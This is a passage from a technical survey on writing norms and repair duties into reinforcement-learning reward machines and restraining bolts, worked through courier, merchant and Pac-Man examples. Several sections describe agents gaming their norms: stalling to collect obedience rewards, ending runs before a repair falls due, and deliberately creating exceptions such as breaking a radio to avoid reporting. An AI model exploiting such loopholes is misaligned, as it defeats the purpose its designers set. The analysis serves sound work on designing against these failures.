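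The reset cancels an achievement obligation that the agent has not met. In the broken promise example, an agent that misses the deadline to apologize is penalized once, and the automaton returns from "apology owed" to "clear". Apologizing the next day then does not change the agent's penalty.

A reset automaton therefore tracks a duty while it is in force but keeps no record that the agent has violated it. If a breach should lead to a repair, the repair needs a separate automaton that the breach triggers. Neufeld and colleagues allow for this by giving every norm its own automaton, so the same label can trigger a penalty in one and start a duty in another.

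### Paying to set a norm aside

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) lets the agent suspend a norm for a step. Each norm consists of a temporal formula and a weight w. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps a norm, the norm's automaton reads the labels and changes state as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state and the agent receives a penalty of w, discounted like any other reward. The agent looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty among those that satisfy each norm on the steps where it is kept.

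The agent has to choose before it knows where its action will lead, so it might keep a norm and then, through bad luck, land in a state that violates it. To avoid getting stuck there, the agent reconsiders all its past choices at every step. It works out which automaton states it could now be in if it had suspended different norms at different times, discards those from which it can no longer satisfy the norms, and picks the one with the lowest past and expected future penalty. The agent can then treat an unlucky step as a suspension and keep following the norm.

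Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. The robot should keep the rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to itself (200), prevent injury to people (40,000) and not talk to people while they are speaking (5). The discount factor was 0.99.

| Situation | Cost of leaving the mess | Cost of vacuuming it | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
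| A puddle that would damage the robot and dries up in three steps | 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97 | 200 | waits |
| Broken glass, and the robot cannot warn the person | at least 5,001 for one step | 200 | vacuums |
| Broken glass, and the robot can interrupt a phone call to warn the person | 103.96, including the warning | 200 | warns and leaves the glass |

The 5,001 is 1 for the dirty room plus 40,000 times the 0.125 probability that the person walks in. In the last case, the robot leaves the glass on the floor forever because discounting limits the total penalty for an endless violation to w/(1 − γ), which is 100 for the cleaning norm. The robot would have vacuumed if the cleaning norm had a weight of 2. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable to discount the wrongness of future violations.

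A suspended step has the same effect on the automaton as Neufeld and colleagues' reset to the previous state, which they say is modelled on suspension. The automaton keeps the agent's progress and has no record of the breach. Suspension is much more demanding in practice, however, because Kasenberg and Scheutz's agent must know all the transition probabilities in advance and each norm doubles the number of combined actions, so ten norms multiply it by 1,024. A reset adds no actions and works with ordinary Q-learning.

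### Least-violating planning

Suspension resembles an earlier method for self-driving cars. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) considers a car that must reach its destination and stay in the right-hand lane, but something blocks that lane. The method measures how badly a run breaks a rule by the steps one would have to erase so that the rest of the run obeys it. Each erased step has a weight equal to the rule's priority multiplied by the step's duration, and the smallest total weight that achieves this is the "level of unsafety".

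To compute this level, they add weighted transitions to the rule's automaton so that it accepts every run. The lowest total weight of any accepting path then equals the level of unsafety. The planner compares routes on the most important group of rules first and moves to the next group only if they tie. Among the least unsafe routes to the destination, it takes the fastest. Unlike Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, this one deals with finite runs in a world without chance.

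*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) takes a related approach, looking for a run that satisfies as many high-priority tasks as possible. Unlike the erasure method, a count of whole tasks does not by itself distinguish a short breach from a long one. The survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) also arranges safety rules in a hierarchy and gives each rule a weight.

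Erasure works well for a breach that goes on for some time, such as driving in the wrong lane, because every further second adds to the penalty. It works less well for repairs. For example, the courier's rule □(lawn → ○report) requires a report at the step after a lawn crossing. If the courier never reports, erasing the crossing is enough to satisfy the rule. If it reports one step late, erasing either the crossing or the idle step after it is enough. With steps of equal length, both runs have a penalty of one erasure, so a courier that has missed its first chance to report gains nothing by reporting late. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's version, the two penalties differ only through discounting. Their paper deals with conflicts between norms and, as Neufeld and colleagues point out, does not mention contrary-to-duty obligations.

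### A state for the repair

A designer can also write the duty to repair directly into a reward machine. The courier's machine needs two states, "clean" and "report due". It charges p₁ for crossing the lawn and p₂ for failing to report:

| Current state | What the courier does | Next state | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | stays off the lawn | clean | 0 |
| clean | crosses | report due | p₁ |
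| report due | reports | clean | 0 |
| report due | neither reports nor crosses | clean or report due | p₂ |
| report due | crosses again without reporting | report due | p₁ + p₂ |

The courier cannot cross and report in the same step, so these rows cover every case. In the fourth row, the designer can either let the reparational obligation lapse after one penalty or keep it in force.

With the long route closed, crossing in silence is worth 8.10 − 0.9p₁ − 0.81p₂, and crossing with a report 7.29 − 0.9p₁. The charge for crossing is the same in both plans, so the choice depends only on p₂. The courier reports if p₂ is greater than 1, whereas no fine could make it report with the trap state.

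Whether the obligation to report lapses makes no difference in that example, because the silent courier delivers after one step and the run ends, but it matters on a longer journey. Suppose the courier is obliged to report and is five steps from delivery. Reporting now delays the delivery by one step and lowers the courier's return by 0.59. If the obligation lapses, staying silent brings a single penalty worth 0.9p₂, so p₂ must exceed 0.66 for reporting to be the better choice. If the obligation stays in force, staying silent brings a penalty of p₂ at each of the five steps, worth 3.69p₂ in total, so p₂ need only exceed 0.16. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) confirms that a reward machine can give a reward on a transition from a state back to itself, which is how an obligation that stays in force produces repeated penalties.

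A debt that stays due also gives the courier a reason to report late. If the debt lapses, a courier that fails to report at the first step, perhaps because it was exploring at random, can only lose time by reporting afterwards. But a debt that stays due is harmful if the repair becomes impossible, for example because there is nobody left to report to. The courier then receives the penalty p₂ at every step whatever it does, so it has the same incentive to end the run early as under a trap state with a penalty per step. A designer can limit this by letting the debt lapse after a fixed time. Neither version penalizes a debt that arises on the last step of a run, so the designer may also need a final penalty for open debts.

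Two separate automata can impose the same penalties as this machine. The first has the violation specification ◇lawn, penalty p₁ and, after its reset, a single state. The second has the specification ◇(lawn ∧ ○¬report), penalty p₂ and the states "clean" and "report due". If the second automaton returns to its previous state after a violation, it remains in "report due", and the pair imposes exactly the same penalties as the machine with the lasting debt on every run.

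If the second automaton returns to its initial state, as Neufeld and colleagues' rule for achievement obligations requires, the debt lapses. The pair then matches the lapsing version of the machine except in the last row. When the courier crosses again at the step when it should have reported, the reset takes the automaton to "clean" and the new crossing creates no debt. The result is strange on a wide lawn, because a courier that needs two steps to cross incurs p₂ halfway and owes no report on the other side, but one that needs three steps does owe a report. A designer can avoid this by triggering the duty when the courier leaves the lawn.

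The pair and the single machine have the same number of combined states, so neither is easier for the agent to learn. Separate automata are easier to change, because a designer can add or remove a norm without editing the others. A single machine can express penalties that are not just the sum of the separate norms' penalties, such as a higher p₁ for a courier that crosses while it still owes a report.

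### More than one debt

The two-state machine records whether the courier owes a report, but not how many it owes. If the courier crosses twice without reporting and each crossing requires its own report, the machine returns to "clean" after the first report. To track two reports, it needs the states "one report due" and "two reports due", and a third report requires another state.

No finite automaton can track every possible number of debts. Suppose a machine has m states, and consider the m + 1 runs in which the courier crosses 0, 1, 2, …, m times without reporting. At least two of these runs must end in the same state. Say they contain i and j crossings, with i smaller than j. If the courier now makes i reports, it has settled its debts in the first run but still owes j − i reports in the second. The machine is in the same state in both cases, so its later charges must be the same.

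*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem for tasks by adding counters to a reward machine. In its example, an agent sees the letter A some number of times, then has to visit B, and then has to visit C exactly as many times as it saw A. An ordinary reward machine cannot express this task. The paper's machine adds 1 to a counter for each A, subtracts 1 for each C, and ends with a reward when the counter reaches zero.

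The same design suits the courier. A crossing incurs a penalty of p₁ and adds 1 to the counter, and a report subtracts 1. While the counter is above zero, every step without a report incurs a penalty of p₂. Bester and colleagues' machines can test only whether a counter is zero, so the penalty at each step is the same for one overdue report as for ten. With ten overdue, the courier still has to make ten reports before the penalties stop.

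A counter saves the designer from writing out the states, but the agent still has to learn what to do for each value. Bester and colleagues limit the length of a run, which also limits the counter. In a run of 100 steps, the courier can owe at most 100 reports, so the counter has up to 101 values and can make the Q-table 101 times as large.

Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, use a stack, a list in which the machine adds and removes symbols only at the top. A stack records the order of symbols as well as their number, which would help if an agent had to undo several harmful acts in reverse order. In one task, the agent finds a treasure in a maze and must retrace its path back. If each entry is one of two symbols, a stack of up to 20 entries can have 2,097,151 different contents, so Varricchione and colleagues also consider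 agents that see only the top k symbols. For k = 1 there are three possibilities, including the empty stack, and in the maze the top symbol is enough to choose the next move.

Seeing only the top of the stack may not be enough to handle debts well. Suppose the courier is one step from delivery and p₂ is 2. Delivering without reporting is worth 0.9 · (10 − 2) = 7.20. Making all its reports first is worth 8.10 if it owes one, 7.29 if it owes two and 6.56 if it owes three. The courier should therefore report first if it owes one or two reports, but deliver without reporting if it owes three. A courier that sees only whether it owes something cannot tell which case it is in. By Varricchione and colleagues' test, an agent loses nothing by seeing only the top of the stack if all situations that look alike to it have the same value and the same best actions.

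The example also shows that, under these charges, the more the courier owes, the less reason it has to start repairing. A designer who wants every breach repaired could make the charge grow with the number of debts, or charge for each open debt when the run ends.

### Whether the primary obligation survives its breach

In the courier's machine, crossing the lawn again while a report is due incurs another p₁. The ban on crossing therefore stays in force after the courier violates it. Deontic logicians have long disagreed about how to represent this, because keeping a primary obligation in force after it is violated leads to the pragmatic oddity.

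Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot illustrated the problem with two rules, that there should be no dog and that if there is a dog, there should be a warning sign. If there is a dog, standard deontic logic implies both that there ought to be no dog and that there ought to be a sign, so every ideal situation has a sign warning of a dog that does not exist. Their solution makes the second duty relative to a context in which someone has already violated the first. *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* distinguishes these "contextual" obligations from ordinary conditional ones.

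In *Avoiding Pragmatic Oddity*, Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo (2022) accept that the duty to have no dog and the duty to put up a sign are both in force once there is a dog. They object only to combining them into a single duty, because nobody who has a dog can comply with it. Their logic allows the combination only if neither duty depends on a violation of the other. To check this, it removes the facts and rules that establish the violation and tests whether the other duty still follows. If a separate by-law required a sign at every house, the duty to put one up would still follow, and the combined duty would be reasonable.

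Separate penalties avoid the odd combination without any such test. An owner with a dog and no sign incurs both penalties, and putting up a sign removes one of them. Getting rid of the dog removes both, because the penalty for the missing sign applies only while there is a dog, so an owner without a dog gains nothing by having a sign. The courier's duties do combine, but this is harmless because it can stay off the lawn from now on and also report its earlier crossing.

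A primary obligation should survive a violation if the agent can still comply with it. The dog's owner can remove the dog at any time. In the promise example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, nobody can help on Friday once Saturday has come, so only the duty to apologize remains. International law is similar. According to the United Nations commentary on state responsibility, the legal consequences of a wrongful act do not affect any continuing duty to comply with the obligation, so a state cannot make reparation instead of stopping the breach.

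Each automaton design gives its own answer, whether or not its designer had the question in mind:

| Design | Primary obligation after a breach |
|---|---|
| Trap state with a single fine | no longer affects what the agent does |
| Reset, punctual | applies at every later step where its condition is true |
| Reset, maintenance | stays in force until the deadline |
| Reset, achievement | ends at the missed deadline and returns with the next trigger |
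| Suspension | applies again at the next step, unless the agent pays again |
| Repair state | depends on the charge for a new breach while a repair is due |

A designer can easily get the last row wrong by leaving p₁ out of the penalty for crossing again. The courier can then cross the lawn any number of times while it owes a report, incurring only p₂ each time. If p₂ is smaller than p₁, a courier that has to cross repeatedly does better to put off reporting than to report after each crossing.

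## Punishing the breach and the failure to repair it separately

The courier has a reason to report its crossing if crossing and failing to report carry separate penalties. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan introduced the normative restraining bolt in 2024. It applies this idea to any set of norms by giving each norm its own violation specification and penalty. They developed it by reversing an older method, which rewarded agents for obeying and so gave them a reason to waste time.

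### Rewarding obedience

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) defines a restraining bolt as a list of temporal formulas, each with its own reward, that an outside authority attaches to a learning agent. The name comes from a *Star Wars* device that forces droids to obey. At every step, the bolt evaluates each formula on the run so far, and the agent receives the reward for each true formula in addition to its task reward. The agent learns in an MDP extended with the states of the formulas' automata, so it can track its progress on each formula.

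The agent doesn't need to perceive the facts that the formulas describe. In one example, a robot serves a party, and the bolt requires it to give each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. Only the bolt can access the guests' ages and what each has received. The robot sees the automaton states and the rewards. In a simulation with two guests, that was enough for the robot to learn the rule in about a minute.

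De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that a trained agent will satisfy the formulas, since a designer may ask for something the agent cannot do. In their experiments, an episode (one training run from start to finish) ended when the agent satisfied the formula, could no longer satisfy it, or had taken the maximum number of actions. This suits tasks such as clearing the bricks in a video game from left to right, but it gives the agent no practice in what to do after an irreparable mistake.

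Conditional norms cause a further problem, because an agent can collect rewards for compliance even when the condition never arises. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. The compliance specification □(pedestrians → stop) is true as long as no pedestrians appear, so the car receives the reward at every step on an empty road and collects more by making the trip longer. Neufeld and colleagues saw this effect in their 2024 experiments, where agents prolonged their runs and got stuck in cycles.

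### Why no reward is the right size

A designer might hope to find a reward large enough to make the agent obey but too small to make it stall. The 2024 paper shows that such a reward need not exist. Its example is a small version of the Travelling Merchant with one rock, one tree and one dangerous area. The merchant earns 50 for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it delivers to the market. A norm forbids it to extract wood, and the bolt adds a reward of r for every step at which it complies. The merchant starts in the dangerous area, and the paper compares three policies:

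| Policy | What the merchant does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | fights its way out, extracts the ore and delivers it | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
| Disobey | does the same but also extracts and delivers the wood | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ |
| Stall | keeps trying to escape, which always fails, until its injuries reach the limit after 15 attempts and cost it 50 | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵ |

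The wood is worth an extra 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰, and extracting it loses the merchant one reward of rγ⁴. Obeying is therefore better than disobeying only if r > 50 + 100γ⁶, which is 103.1 for γ = 0.9. Stalling brings five more rewards than obeying, at steps 10 to 14, but the merchant gives up its earnings and is injured. Obeying is better than stalling only if

r(γ¹⁰ + … + γ¹⁴) < 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵,

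which means that r must be below 60.0. No number is both above 103.1 and below 60.0. The following values show what the merchant prefers as the reward grows:

| r | Obey | Disobey | Stall | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 401 | 436 | 387 | disobey |
| 80 | 596 | 612 | 625 | stall |
| 110 | 792 | 787 | 863 | stall |

Changing the discount factor might create a gap between the two limits, but Neufeld and colleagues point out that the designer may already have tuned it for the agent's main task.

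The calculation assumes that the merchant loses only one reward by extracting wood and receives the next one as usual. But the automaton for a compliance specification has a trap state, so the merchant would lose every reward from step 4 to step 9. A reward above 22.0 would then make obeying better than disobeying, and rewards between 22.0 and 60.0 would seem to work.

They fail because the merchant has a fourth option, which is to let one escape attempt fail and then obey. This earns one more reward of r but delays everything else by a step, which multiplies the value of obeying by 0.9. It is better than obeying at once whenever r is above 21.6. So even with the trap state, no reward makes prompt obedience the best policy, although the margin is narrow.

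### Anderson's sanction

Neufeld and colleagues replaced the rewards with penalties, following an idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson. In 1958 Anderson proposed defining "p is obligatory" as "necessarily, if p is false, then S", where S can be read as "a sanction is due". On this definition, an agent gains nothing by fulfilling an obligation, and a conditional obligation has no consequences while its condition is false.

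If all norms share a single sanction S, Anderson's definition has the same weakness as a single temporal formula. If killing necessarily leads to S, then killing brutally does too. The duty to kill gently, if one kills, therefore follows from the duty not to kill and adds nothing to it. Killing gently also leads to S, so a murderer has no reason to prefer it to killing brutally. A normative restraining bolt avoids this problem by giving each norm a separate sanction with its own size.

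Anderson also assumed that S can be avoided. This assumption causes a problem when a merchant's only road leads through a dangerous area. Numerical penalties don't need it, because an agent that cannot avoid every penalty can still try to minimize the total.

### The normative restraining bolt

A designer builds a normative restraining bolt in four steps:

1. For each norm i, write a violation specification ψᵢ, for example by negating the compliance specification.
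2. Choose a penalty rᵢ greater than zero for each norm.
3. Translate each ψᵢ into an automaton and add the automaton states to the agent's MDP.
4. At each step, subtract rᵢ from the agent's reward if the automaton for ψᵢ enters its accepting state, and then reset that automaton.

The reward in the extended MDP is therefore

R′(q₁, …, q_N, s, a) = R(s, a) − Σ rᵢ,

where the sum runs over the norms that the agent violates at this step. The labels can also name the agent's action, so the designer can refer to "unload" directly instead of describing its effects.

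In the small example, obeying is now worth 75.4, disobeying 143.0 − 0.656r and stalling −10.3. The penalty r must again exceed 103.1 to make the merchant obey, but it no longer has an upper limit, because neither obeying nor stalling incurs it.

The designer can permit exceptions by adding a formula for the exceptional case, with a reward that cancels the penalty. In one test, Neufeld and colleagues set a penalty of 100 for extracting wood and a reward of 100 for extracting it while carrying no wood. The trained merchant extracted wood exactly once.

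### Two penalties for the pacifist merchant

The 2024 bolt gives the merchant's pacifist norms these penalties:

| Norm | Violation specification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of dangerous areas | ◇at_danger | 5 |
| Unload if attacked there | ◇(at_danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload) | 120 |

At each step, the merchant incurs no penalty if it is outside the dangerous areas, a penalty of 5 if it is under attack and unloads, and a penalty of 125 if it is under attack and does anything else. Because penalties add up, they can distinguish these three cases, which a single true-or-false formula cannot do.

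The penalty for entering, like the courier's penalty for crossing, is the same whatever the merchant does next, so the duty to unload still affects its choice. This holds for any two positive penalties, although the merchant's other rewards can outweigh penalties that are too small.

The two norms stay distinct because each has its own formula, and the original restraining bolt could do the same with two rewards. The only effect of using penalties instead of rewards is to remove the incentive to stall. A designer who intends the compensatory reading can leave out the penalty for entering.

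After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant unloaded its goods in the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid. It then went around the second dangerous area, although the route through it offered more resources. Without the reset after each violation, entering the second area would have added no penalty, and the merchant would have gone through it.

Neufeld and colleagues reported in 2025 that a merchant with only the ban on dangerous areas circles near its home until the episode times out, so they had to configure the game to keep the merchant moving towards the market. The pacifist run therefore shows that the merchant responds correctly to a violation it cannot avoid, but not that it can judge when reaching the market is worth a violation.

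In another 2025 test, the merchant had a duty to reach the market before sunset, and this duty took priority over the ban. The merchant went through the first area to arrive in time and avoided the second. This is a better way to make the merchant travel, because the designer uses a norm to state why the violation is necessary.

Neufeld and colleagues tested a contrary-to-duty obligation in a larger game in 2026, using neural networks in place of the Q-table. Pac-Man was forbidden to eat ghosts but also had to eat one before it scored 100 points, and it had to stop for a turn after eating one. They trained 20 agents with each of two learning algorithms, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and tested each agent in 10,000 games:

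| Average per game | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosts eaten | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| Failures to stop afterwards | 0 | 0.0032 |

The PPO agents failed to stop after about one ghost in 340. Agents without norms failed to stop about 3.4 times per game. These results are strong evidence that separate penalties work when the response is a single action the agent can take immediately.

Duties with a deadline may be harder to learn. When the agents learned from images of the game instead of prepared data such as the ghosts' positions, training failed on the conflicting norms. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler attribute this to the delay between passing up a ghost and the penalty at 100 points. A duty to report or apologise by a certain time involves the same kind of delay.

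### Ending the run before the repair is due

Rewards for obedience give an agent a reason to prolong its run. Penalties can give it a reason to end the run early, and a repair deadline makes this especially easy. Let b be the breach, a the repair and δ the deadline. The violation specification is then:

◇(b ∧ (¬a U δ))

The formula ¬a U δ is true only if the deadline δ arrives during the run, so it is false if the agent commits the breach and the run ends before the deadline. The repair is then still pending in the automaton, and the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it undone.

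Suppose the courier has to report a crossing before nightfall, which comes at step 6, and delivering the parcel ends the run. Crossing the lawn and delivering at step 2 without reporting is worth 8.10 − 0.9p₁, where p₁ is the penalty for crossing. Reporting before delivery lowers the value to 7.29 − 0.9p₁. The penalty for not reporting, p₂, appears in neither value, so the designer cannot make the courier report by raising it. The courier behaves as it would with a trap state, even though its automaton could still have detected a missed deadline.

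Maintenance obligations do not have this gap. A robot that opens a door it must keep closed incurs the penalty at once, so it gains nothing by ending the run afterwards.

The 2026 Pac-Man experiments may contain an example of this escape. In one test, the agents had only the two conflicting norms, never to eat a ghost and to eat one before scoring 100 points. The DQN agents failed to eat a ghost in time in 41% of games, and they ate 0.09 ghosts per game on average. So they violated neither norm in at least half of the games, which is possible only if those games ended before they reached 100 points. They won 18% of games, compared with 84% for agents without norms.

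Losing a game subtracts 500 points, and the researchers considered penalties of up to 5,000, so losing early may have carried a smaller penalty than violating either norm. Poor training is another possible explanation. PPO agents with the same norms ate about one ghost per game and won 82% of the time.

The remedy is to count the end of the run as a deadline. LTLf can describe the last step of a run with the formula ¬○⊤, "there is no next step", so the designer might replace δ with δ ∨ ¬○⊤. This works for judging a finished run but fails during learning. At every step, the bolt evaluates its formulas on the run so far, and the current step is always the last step of that run. As soon as the agent committed the breach, it would incur the penalty for not repairing it, and the reset would then cancel the duty.

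The environment therefore has to signal the real end of the run. De Giacomo and colleagues have a label for this, "Done", which becomes true when the world reaches its final configuration. They introduced it so that a designer could delay a reward until the end of an episode, but it also closes the gap in the repair duty:

◇(b ∧ (¬a U (δ ∨ done)))

Delivering in silence now incurs p₂, so the courier again reports if p₂ is greater than 1.

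The automaton must also read the labels of the final state. In the 2024 and 2025 versions of the normative restraining bolt, it reads the labels of the state the agent acts in, so the designer has to add a step after the delivery. The 2026 version doesn't need this step because it reads the labels of the state the agent arrives in.

If the courier commits its breach on the last step, it incurs p₂ without having had time to report, so the designer may want the run to continue briefly after the delivery. A training program that cuts episodes short to save time should not label the cut-off as "done", because the agent might still have made the repair before the deadline.

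### Making the duty inapplicable

An agent can also escape a duty by bringing about an exception to it. Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, call this norm avoidance, in which the agent follows the formal rule but circumvents its purpose. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives the example of people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go out for walks. In another example, an automated tram must keep to the speed limit unless it is late. It waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, which makes it late, and then speeds.

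Suppose the tram must also report any speeding violation. When it is late, it is allowed to speed, so it commits no violation and has nothing to report. This one exception removes both the primary obligation and the contrary-to-duty obligation. An exception can also apply to the repair alone. If the courier doesn't have to report when its radio is broken, it can cross the lawn and break the radio to avoid reporting.

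A normative restraining bolt does not prevent an agent from creating an exception on purpose, because the reward for an exception cancels the penalty however the exception came about. For example, the merchant that may extract wood only while carrying none could throw its wood away to regain the permission. Only the game's own punishment for unloading goods outside the market discourages this.

Avoiding a duty is not always wrong, however. A courier that stays off the lawn also avoids the duty to report, and this is exactly what its designer wants. Alcaraz's definition therefore considers how the exception arose and what else the agent could have done. He calls a norm "defeated" when an exception makes it inapplicable, and an agent that does not comply with a defeated norm commits no violation. He accepts such non-compliance in two situations:

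- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent cannot reach its goal while complying with it.
- The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and every compliant path to that goal would have defeated it.

Any other non-compliance with a defeated norm counts as norm avoidance. Alcaraz's wording requires both conditions, but he probably means that either is enough. In one of his test cases, a car drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road. He counts this as correct, although it meets only the condition about outside causes.

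To apply the definition, the agent learns separate estimates of future violations, non-compliance and defeated norms, as well as rewards. It is responsible for defeating a norm if it chose an action that made this more likely than another available action would have, and it remembers this for the rest of the run. Alcaraz proposes three methods, which rank actions by a list of priorities and use each priority only to break ties in the ones before it:

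| Method | Priorities, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Lex | avoid violations; comply with norms that the agent itself defeated; maximise reward |
| Lex-C | avoid violations; comply with norms that the agent itself defeated; reach as many goals as possible; comply with all other defeated norms; maximise reward |
| Lex-O | the same as Lex-C, but non-compliance is excused if the agent defeated the norm on a compliant path to another goal |

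In tests across six small environments without chance events, an agent that only maximised its reward behaved correctly in one, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six.

Lex fails when an obstacle blocks the road but the car could take a legal detour. The car did not cause the obstacle, so Lex lets it drive on the pavement, whereas Lex-C makes it take the detour. Lex-C and Lex-O differ when a household may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has used less than its optimal share of a common pool. If the household uses less because it gave some to its neighbours, Lex-O lets it buy and Lex-C does not. Alcaraz considers buying correct here, but he suggests Lex-C for designers who disagree.

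These results show that the methods follow the definition, but they are little evidence of how well the definition works in other cases. Alcaraz constructed the six cases from the definition's distinctions: who defeated the norm, whether a compliant alternative exists and whether the agent has a second goal. None of the cases includes a contrary-to-duty obligation.

The approach would still apply to the courier. A courier that breaks its radio is responsible for defeating its duty to report. Lex would therefore count its silence as non-compliance and put avoiding that ahead of saving time, so the courier would leave the radio intact and report. For this to work, the designer has to specify when each norm is defeated and, for Lex-C and Lex-O, which states are goals. Alcaraz notes that the methods do not cover agents that work together. Two couriers could break each other's radios, so that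 neither would be responsible for defeating its own duty.

Designers may also want to allow violations they did not foresee. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) proposes a value-based restraining bolt, which permits a violation if the human values behind the norm justify it. Designers then don't have to list every exception in advance. But an agent that can create the circumstances that justify a violation has the same incentive as the tram, so a value-based bolt would also need some test of who created them.

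## How large the penalties must be

A normative restraining bolt gives each norm its own violation specification and penalty, but the designer must choose how large each penalty is. If a penalty is too small, the agent will violate the norm whenever doing so increases its total reward, and if it is too large, the agent may stop doing its task. The courier's case is simple enough that we can calculate the required penalties exactly.

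### The courier's thresholds

The courier incurs p₁ for crossing the lawn and p₂ for failing to report the crossing. Its three plans are worth:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Take the long route | 5.31 |
| Cross and report | 7.29 − 0.9p₁ |
| Cross in silence | 8.10 − 0.9p₁ − 0.81p₂ |

As before, a courier that crosses reports if p₂ is greater than 1, whatever the size of p₁.

A courier that would report a crossing prefers the long route if 5.31 > 7.29 − 0.9p₁, that is, if p₁ exceeds about 2.20. If p₂ is below 1, the courier would not report a crossing, and p₁ must exceed 3.10 − 0.9p₂ to keep it off the lawn. Without any duty to report, p₁ would have to exceed 3.10. The duty lowers this threshold because it takes away part of what the courier gains by crossing.

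The penalty p₁ also has an upper limit. Suppose the long route is closed and the courier can stand still until the run times out, which is worth 0. Crossing the lawn and reporting it is better than standing still only if p₁ is below 8.10. With a larger penalty, the courier stands still and never delivers the parcel.

| p₁ | p₂ | Long route open | Long route closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2.20 | below 1 | crosses in silence | crosses in silence |
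| 3.10 to 8.10 | below 1 | long route | crosses in silence |
| below 2.20 | above 1 | crosses and reports | crosses and reports |
| 2.20 to 8.10 | above 1 | long route | crosses and reports |
| above 8.10 | above 1 | long route | does not deliver |

The courier behaves as the sub-ideal reading requires only if p₂ is above 1 and p₁ is between 2.20 and 8.10. A designer can widen the range for p₁ by adding a norm that requires delivery by step 7, with a penalty p₃. Standing still then lowers the courier's return by 0.48p₃, and the upper limit on p₁ rises to 8.10 + 0.53p₃. With p₃ = 10, the limit is 13.4.

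These thresholds depend on the rewards and the discount factor, so a designer who changes either has to recalculate the penalties. If the delivery earns 100 instead of 10, every threshold is ten times as high. Penalties of p₁ = 5 and p₂ = 2, which work well for the original courier, would then leave the courier crossing in silence on every trip. If the discount factor is 0.99 instead of 0.9, delays reduce the value of the delivery much less, and the penalties need only exceed 0.29 for p₁ and 0.10 for p₂.

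### When a repair may serve as a price

If p₂ is above 1 and p₁ is below 2.20, the courier crosses the lawn on every trip and reports every crossing. Reporting becomes a routine part of taking the short cut. Raising p₂ makes no difference, because a courier that always reports never incurs it. At p₁ = 2, for example, crossing with a report is worth 5.49 whether p₂ is 2 or 2,000. A designer who checks only whether the courier reports its crossings will miss the problem that it crosses on every trip.

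Whether this is a fault depends on the norm. Robert Cooter's *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* (1999) contrasts two ways the law can treat a harmful act. Under a liability right, people may do the act if they pay the victim an amount equal to the loss, as when a company causes a nuisance and compensates its neighbours. Under a prohibition, such as those on fraud and reckless driving, they may not do it at all, and the payment should exceed the wrongdoer's gain.

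For the courier, a liability right means setting p₁ to the harm to the lawn's owner that remains after the report. The courier then crosses when the short cut is worth more to it than this harm, and the designer does not need to know how much the courier gains. This compensatory reading suits many business rules. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, in *Towards an Abstract Framework for Compliance*, model a regulation as a primary obligation with a chain of compensations for companies that fail to meet it. For a prohibition, the designer must instead calculate the courier's gain to find the required threshold of 2.20.

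A liability right makes sense only if someone can compensate for the loss. Cooter points out that a court can use the market price to compensate the owner of a wrecked car, but that a parent may find no sum of money equivalent to a child's life. Similarly, no later act by Forrester's gentle murderer can make up for the killing. In such cases, the upper limit on p₁ is not a problem. If a courier could deliver its parcel only by running someone over, it should leave the parcel undelivered, and its designer should set the penalty high enough to ensure this.

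Economists disagree about how often people treat a fine as a price. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Lateness increased and did not fall when the centres dropped the fine. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, tried to replicate the effect in a survey. They found that fines deterred people and saw little sign that fines weakened social motives, but they caution that a survey is not a field experiment.

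A fine cannot weaken the courier's sense of obligation, because the courier has none. The norm affects its choices only through the penalty. A reinforcement-learning agent of this kind weighs every penalty against what it would gain from the violation, and a prohibition is a penalty that always outweighs the gain.

### Unreliable reports and unreliable detection

Now suppose that the courier's report gets through with probability c rather than with certainty, and that the courier can try only once and incurs p₂ if the attempt fails. Crossing and reporting is then worth 7.29 − 0.9p₁ − 0.81(1 − c)p₂, which is better than silence only if p₂ exceeds 1/c. This means p₂ must be above 2 if half of all reports fail, and above 10 if nine in ten fail.

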